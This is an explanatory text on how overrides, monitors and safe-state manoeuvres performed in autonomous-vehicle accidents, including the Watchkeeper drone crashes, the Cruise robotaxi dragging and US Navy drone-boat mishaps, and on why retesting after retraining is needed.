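When engineers retrain a neural network, its earlier record of safe hours no longer describes the software on the vehicle. Fixing one fault may also introduce another. Littlewood and Wright, of City University's Centre for Software Reliability, treat the length of the next test after a failure and repair as a separate statistical problem. Adding new test hours to the old total would assume that the repair had made nothing worse.

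When engineers replace the network, they don't have to repeat the proof of a separate monitor or sidecar if its code, sensors, limits and vehicle are unchanged, but they do have to retest how the new network interacts with it. Suppose the old network issued a dangerous command once in 1,000 hours and the new one does so once in 100. If the protective parts still miss one dangerous command in a million, the accident rate rises tenfold.

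After each change, engineers should therefore repeat at least:

- closed-loop simulations of the whole mission, including every past failure and cases near the limits;
- timing and data-format tests on the real processor;
- a count of how often the monitor intervenes, and a check that the network stays in conditions where the backup controller works;
- override tests in which the new network behaves differently before, during or after a takeover.

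The satellite's watchdog predicts the network's performance using a statistical model of activity inside the network. Retraining changes that activity, so engineers have to refit and retest the watchdog, even if the new network's commands look much the same.

Operators may need retraining too. If the old survey software always slowed the vehicle before a turn and the new version does not, an operator who relied on that cue will take longer to notice a wrong turn. The tests should include a few people who have used the old version for months, because newcomers have not learned to rely on how it behaves.

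This procedure works when engineers train the network on the ground and release an update every few weeks. It fails if the vehicle learns during the mission, because there may be no time to test the new version before the vehicle uses it. Hobbs and colleagues expect that such a vehicle would depend heavily on its watchdogs and safety limits, and they say that concrete steps for verifying it do not yet exist.

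## What have accidents shown about overrides and safe states?

Tests leave out conditions that nobody thought of, and some of these occur later in service. In September 2013 Britain's Military Aviation Authority confirmed that the Watchkeeper, an army surveillance drone, was airworthy. By June 2018, five of the 54 Watchkeepers had crashed. The military inquiries into these crashes are useful for studying overrides because investigators could compare the crews' commands with the flight computers' records, in one case to within a twentieth of a second.

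A Watchkeeper weighs up to 500 kilograms and has a wingspan of nearly 11 metres. Its onboard computer moves the control surfaces, and a crew in a container on the ground sends commands such as "land" and "abort" instead of flying it with a stick.

### A landing recorded at 325 feet

On 2 November 2015 an army crew was bringing Watchkeeper WK006 back to Boscombe Down, an airfield in southern England. The cloud base was below 100 feet, and visibility on the ground was 200 metres. The ground equipment that normally guides landings had failed, so the aircraft relied on satellite navigation.

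The computer has to detect when the wheels touch the runway. A prototype had a switch on the landing gear for this, but such switches had failed on an earlier drone, and rough landing strips could damage them. Thales, the manufacturer, therefore chose to infer the touchdown in software. The Defence Safety Authority's *Service Inquiry Watchkeeper 006* (2016) explains how this worked. The computer began looking for a touchdown when laser altimeters under the fuselage gave a height of less than 1 metre. It then registered one if, for a tenth of a second,

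$$a - q > 7$$

where $a$ is the upward acceleration in metres per second squared, measured relative to steady flight, and $q$ is the rate at which the nose is rising, in degrees per second. In a normal landing, the runway pushes the aircraft upwards and the nose drops, so $a$ is positive, $q$ is negative and the difference is large.

As WK006 began its approach, the lasers reflected off cloud just below it and gave heights of less than a metre, although the aircraft was more than 300 feet up. The aircraft was also above its glide path and pitched down at up to 12 degrees a second to reach it. If $a$ was −4 at that moment, for example, the difference was −4 + 12 = 8, enough to count as a touchdown.

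The first two approaches ended safely because of another check. If the aircraft was not rolling along the runway within 2.8 seconds of the computer starting to monitor for touchdown, the computer aborted the landing and climbed away. After the first abort, the crew sent the "land" command again, expecting the aircraft to resume its approach. The aircraft turned towards the start of the landing route instead, and the crew had to abort manually.

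Before the third approach, the crew selected "master override", which suppresses every automatic abort.

| Time | Height | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 15:45:40 | In the circuit | The crew selects master override |
| 15:49:46 | 362 ft (110 m) | The lasers read 0.34 and 0.94 metres, and the computer starts looking for a touchdown |
| 15:49:47 | Just below 362 ft | The computer registers a touchdown, then a bounce |
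| 15:49:49 | 325 ft (99 m) | The 2.8 seconds run out, but the override prevents an abort, and the computer records the aircraft as on the ground |
| 15:50:25 | 136 ft (41 m) | The computer detects faulty laser readings and stops using them, but again does not abort |
| 15:50:46 | 23 ft (7 m) | The computer starts its after-landing routine, which uses the tail to push the nose down |
| 15:50:48 | 0 | The aircraft hits the runway 35 degrees nose down |

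The after-landing routine was meant to press the nose wheel onto the runway for steering. This is harmless on the ground, but at 7 metres it put the aircraft into a dive. Nobody was hurt. The crash wrote off a £1 million aircraft, according to The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016).

For nearly a minute, the crew could still have prevented the crash, because master override does not block a manual abort and any abort resets the computer's record to "in air". But cloud hid the aircraft, and the two clues on the screen were obscure. One was "Land Status Timeout", which the crew had already seen twice. The other was a brief "Air Jump", the computer's term for a bounce. The aircraft was still more than 300 feet up, so a pilot who knew that a bounce can only follow a touchdown could have realised that something was badly wrong.

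### Turning off twenty checks to get past one

The crew's choice seems less strange given which overrides were available. The computer could abort a landing for 20 reasons, and 12 of them had individual overrides. The time limit that had ended the first two approaches had no override of its own, so a crew could bypass it only with master override, which also suppressed the other 19 checks.

The labels for the ground-proximity and altitude-deviation overrides were also swapped, a known fault, so a crew had to select "altitude deviation" to suppress a false ground-proximity warning. The crew had done this before the first approach, following the official procedure for low cloud. This removed an earlier layer of protection, because the false laser readings would otherwise have triggered a ground-proximity abort.

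The Defence Safety Authority (2016) called the selection of master override premature. Thales had recommended it for cases where another go-around could put lives at greater risk. WK006 did not need to land that urgently. It could have flown for about seven more hours, based on its fuel load and average consumption, and the crew's permitted working day had about three hours left. The captain still reported feeling pressed for time. The crew's landing slot ended at 4 p.m., it would soon be dark, and the ground team was out of practice at recovering the aircraft at night. Waiting therefore had drawbacks too, but the crew had time to telephone the manufacturer and ask what the timeout meant.

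The officer who had authorised the flight was in the control station but did not put on a headset, so he could not discuss the problem fully with the crew. He had no specific training in authorising Watchkeeper flights, and the inquiry found no evidence of a formal risk assessment for the override. Requiring a second person's approval is a weak safeguard if that person knows no more about the override than the people asking to use it.

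The inquiry attributed the accident to the cloud, the use of laser heights so early in the approach, and flawed software logic. It recommended a software change to prevent the system from registering a touchdown in flight. The panel also objected that the computer never compared the first laser readings with its barometric or satellite height, either of which would have revealed an error of more than 300 feet.

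A similar crash had happened a year earlier. On 16 October 2014, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*, Watchkeeper WK031 pitched into the ground at West Wales Airport after its computer wrongly registered a landing. Master override was on then too, and because the laser altimeters were also faulty, the computer began checking for touchdown at 20 metres instead of 1. The army resumed flights in March 2015 and Thales wrote a paper on possible modifications that June, but in November the software could still register a landing in mid-air.

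In both crashes, the override removed a protection that would probably have saved the aircraft, but it did not create the fault. Banning master override would have left the crew of WK006 with an aircraft that still would not land in cloud, whereas correcting the touchdown test would have removed the reason to use the override.

Two more Watchkeepers crashed in early 2017. According to Janes, ice in an airspeed probe disrupted the flight controls of one, which stalled, and investigators believed that a computer failure had left the other without a working backup. Lieutenant General Richard Felton, who had headed the safety authority, criticised Thales and the Ministry of Defence for not fully understanding how the aircraft worked and for burdening its crews with too much complexity. The two accident reports recommended more than 50 modifications.

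### Cutting the engine during a go-around

In the fifth loss, the computer made the opposite error and failed to register a real landing. On 13 June 2018, WK050 landed at West Wales Airport beyond its planned touchdown point and veered to the right. As it neared the end of the runway, the computer aborted the landing and powered up the engine, and the aircraft climbed away. The pilot cut the engine at 12 metres. The aircraft glided over a road and hit a tree near a school, about 900 metres beyond the touchdown point, according to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*.

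The Ministry of Defence's redacted report (2019) on the Watchkeeper crash near Aberporth concluded that "the pressing of the engine cut was the cause of the accident" (quoted in UAS Vision, *Report Reveals Watchkeeper Crashed into Tree near Aberporth*). If the crew had done nothing, the aircraft would have completed its go-around and the crew could have tried to land again.

Cutting the engine is sensible when an aircraft is rolling towards the end of a runway, but a few seconds later the same command removes the power the aircraft needs to climb. The pilot had very little time to recognise the change, and nothing had prepared the crew for an aircraft that took off again after landing. It is fair to call the engine cut "the cause" in the sense that it was the last event that could have gone differently, but the pilot faced that decision because the computer had failed to detect the landing.

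A designer could make the engine cut depend on height. If the aircraft is climbing below 100 metres, for instance, the control station could show "aircraft climbing: cut engine?" and require a second press. This would have given the pilot of WK050 a chance to reconsider, but it would also delay the command if the aircraft were climbing towards people. The delay may still be worthwhile if the aircraft has a working go-around.

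A stricter touchdown test makes the computer less likely to register a landing that hasn't happened, but it can also cause it to miss more real ones. Thales said in 2019 that it had addressed the vast majority of the inquiries' recommendations. The public accounts do not show whether any change made after the earlier crashes contributed to the computer's failure to detect the landing in 2018.

### Pulling over with a person under the car

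On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, then drove on for about 20 feet (6 metres) at 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h) with her underneath. She was seriously injured but survived.

Cruise hired an engineering firm, Exponent, to find the technical causes. Exponent found that the car had correctly detected and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan before the impact. The car then classified the collision as a side impact and pulled over instead of making an emergency stop, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

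Pulling over is a good response to many collisions, because a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause a second crash. The manoeuvre is safe only if nobody is under or directly in front of the car, and the software had lost track of the pedestrian at that point. A camera on the left side could see her feet and lower legs from the impact until the car stopped. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her.

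The car's estimate of its own position was also wrong. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb, so there was little to gain from pulling over even if the collision had been a side impact.

When software cannot determine what a vehicle has hit, it should compare the harm from each possible mistake, because the most likely explanation may not be the one that matters most. Suppose that staying in the lane after a side impact carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of another serious injury, and that driving on with a person underneath is certain to cause one. Pulling over is then better only if the chance that somebody is under the car is below about 1 in 1,000, so the car should stay where it is even if a side impact is 99% likely.

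People had almost no time to correct the mistake. The car would have covered the 20 feet in about 1.8 seconds at a constant 7.7 miles an hour, or about 3.5 seconds if it accelerated steadily from rest to that speed. In that time, a remote operator would have had to realise from the video that a person was trapped and stop the car. Even 3.5 seconds is not much longer than a driver in the seat takes on average just to take over. According to Fox Business, the review found that a human driver would have done better. This is plausible, because a driver who had just seen and felt the car hit somebody would have a strong reason to stop and look.

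In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that they would stay in place after a collision of this kind. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended its driverless permits on 24 October. In a statement on the outside reviews, Cruise says that one of the department's reasons was Cruise's failure to disclose, at a meeting the morning after the collision, that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Regulators need to know what a vehicle did after the first impact to judge whether its safe state is safe.

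### Two drone-boat mishaps in US Navy tests

In July 2025, an unmanned boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, a second unmanned boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, went over its deck and landed back in the water. Saronic made one of the boats and BlackSea Technologies made the other. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift while the other approaches at high speed and strikes a wave before riding up over it.

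A few weeks earlier, in another test, a support boat was towing a BlackSea vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

No official investigation of either mishap is public. Most of what is known comes from Reuters, which published the video in August 2025 and spoke to a dozen people familiar with the programme. One person with direct knowledge attributed both mishaps to software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. This outline is credible, but the cause is not established, because the source is anonymous and the Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment.

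The outline describes a common arrangement in which a boat's own system runs the engine and rudder, another company's software sets its course, and operators start, stop and supervise both. Each part can work correctly while the combination fails. For example, a lost connection might prevent the boat from carrying out a throttle command from the external software. If the connection returns while the boat is under tow, and the command has no expiry time, the engine could start without anyone asking for it at that moment. Nobody has reported that this happened, but the possibility shows why a vessel under tow needs its propulsion physically disconnected, since the people nearby cannot see which commands are waiting.

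The July collision raises a different problem. A stalled boat is fairly safe alone in open water, but in a group of fast boats it is an obstacle, and the others' control systems need to register that it has stopped. The test's designers could have made any boat's failure stop the whole group, or had the remaining boats keep clear of the failed one, but whether they did either is not public.

After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. The timing suggests a connection, but neither the unit nor the Pentagon has confirmed one, and L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. Several facts that would matter most to another designer remain unreported:

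- which software was commanding each boat, and what its last command was;
- whether the moving boat detected the stalled one;
- whether anybody pressed a stop control, and how the boat responded;
- what the operators' screens showed;
- what the Navy or the companies changed afterwards.

### A termination that worked and a watch that didn't

Two investigations published in 2026 bear directly on intervention, although the accidents happened earlier.

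On 11 December 2025, an experimental fixed-wing drone was on a test flight over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in England, when a navigation module fault made it leave its geofenced area. The crew lost command and control. They confirmed that the drone was over a safe area and terminated the flight. The drone came down without reported injuries. This account comes from Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, AAIB (2026).

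The geofence failed along with the position data it depended on. Terminating the flight helped because it worked when ordinary control had failed, and because somebody first checked what was below the drone. The operator has since added logic that switches to other navigation sources, and changed the display to alert the remote pilot clearly when the position data look wrong. The alert may be the more valuable change for intervention, since it gives the pilot more time to choose where the drone comes down.

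In the other accident, on Lake Erie on 10 August 2024, a motor yacht ran over a 16-foot unmanned boat that was collecting water samples for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The boat caught in one of the yacht's propeller units and was a total loss, at $186,000, while the yacht had $100,000 of damage (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*). The NTSB found that the boat was hard for others to detect and that its operators had not monitored it properly (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*).

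A remote watchkeeper who sees a yacht approaching may be able to move the boat or call the yacht by radio. Neither is possible if nobody is paying attention, so a stop or steering command would have added little protection that day. The NTSB made six recommendations in October 2026, including national safety standards for such vessels. No existing standard covers how easily others can detect these vessels or how they avoid collisions.

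### Did an override exist, and did it help?

| Accident | Was there an override? | Could people use it in time? | Did using it help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watchkeeper WK006, 2015 | Yes: master override and manual abort | Yes, both | Master override made the crash possible; nobody used the abort on the last approach |
| Watchkeeper WK050, 2018 | Yes: engine cut | Yes | No: it turned a go-around into a crash |
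| Cruise taxi, 2023 | Nobody at the wheel | No: the car moved for only a few seconds | Nobody intervened |
| Lake Erie boat, 2024 | Remote watch | Not without proper monitoring | No successful intervention |
| Navy boats, 2025 | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Salisbury Plain drone, 2025 | Yes: flight termination | Yes | Yes: the drone came down over a safe area |

The Watchkeeper crews had the most authority and, in these two cases, used it to override automatic aborts that were working. They lacked information about what the computer had registered and why. In the Cruise accident, protecting the pedestrian required a correct decision within a few seconds, which a remote operator could not have made, however much authority they had.

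Unlike the others, the Salisbury Plain team had a safe place to end the flight, an area with nobody in it. It would be a mistake to copy the command without also copying the restriction on where the drone could fly.

The comparison also shows why "more human control" is too vague to be a design goal. A manual abort with a clear explanation would have helped the crew of WK006, but an easier way to cut the engine would not have helped with WK050, because its pilot cut the engine without difficulty.

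### Why accidents cannot give a success rate

These cases cannot show how often overrides help, because investigators mostly study interventions that ended badly. If the crew of WK006 had given up after the second abort and waited for better weather, the only record would have been a few lines in a logbook.

Accident reports alone can make an override look harmful because they leave out the crashes it prevented. Suppose crews use an override on 1,000 landings, and it makes no difference on 980, prevents a crash on 18 and causes a crash on 2. A researcher who reads only accident reports finds the two crashes it caused and may conclude that the designers should remove it, although it prevented nine times as many. Evidence about automatic manoeuvres has the same gap. The Cruise investigation describes one pull-over that injured somebody, but estimating how often pull-overs cause injuries would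 also require the number that ended safely.

Other records, such as the count of Auto GCAS rescues, are biased in the opposite direction. Publicity also skews which failures are well known. The Navy collision became widely known because Reuters obtained a video, and the Fire Scout flight because the aircraft headed for Washington. Less publicized failures may be just as informative.

To calculate a rate, an operator of unmanned vehicles would have to log every override and every automatic abort, even when nothing happened afterwards. Engineers could then replay each one in a simulator to estimate what would have happened otherwise. If they replayed 200 uses of master override and found that 10 had suppressed an abort the aircraft needed, the estimated rate of harmful use would be 5%. But the simulator would have to reproduce the fault. In a simulator that left out the reflection of lasers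 from cloud, WK006 would have landed normally, and engineers would have counted its override as harmless.
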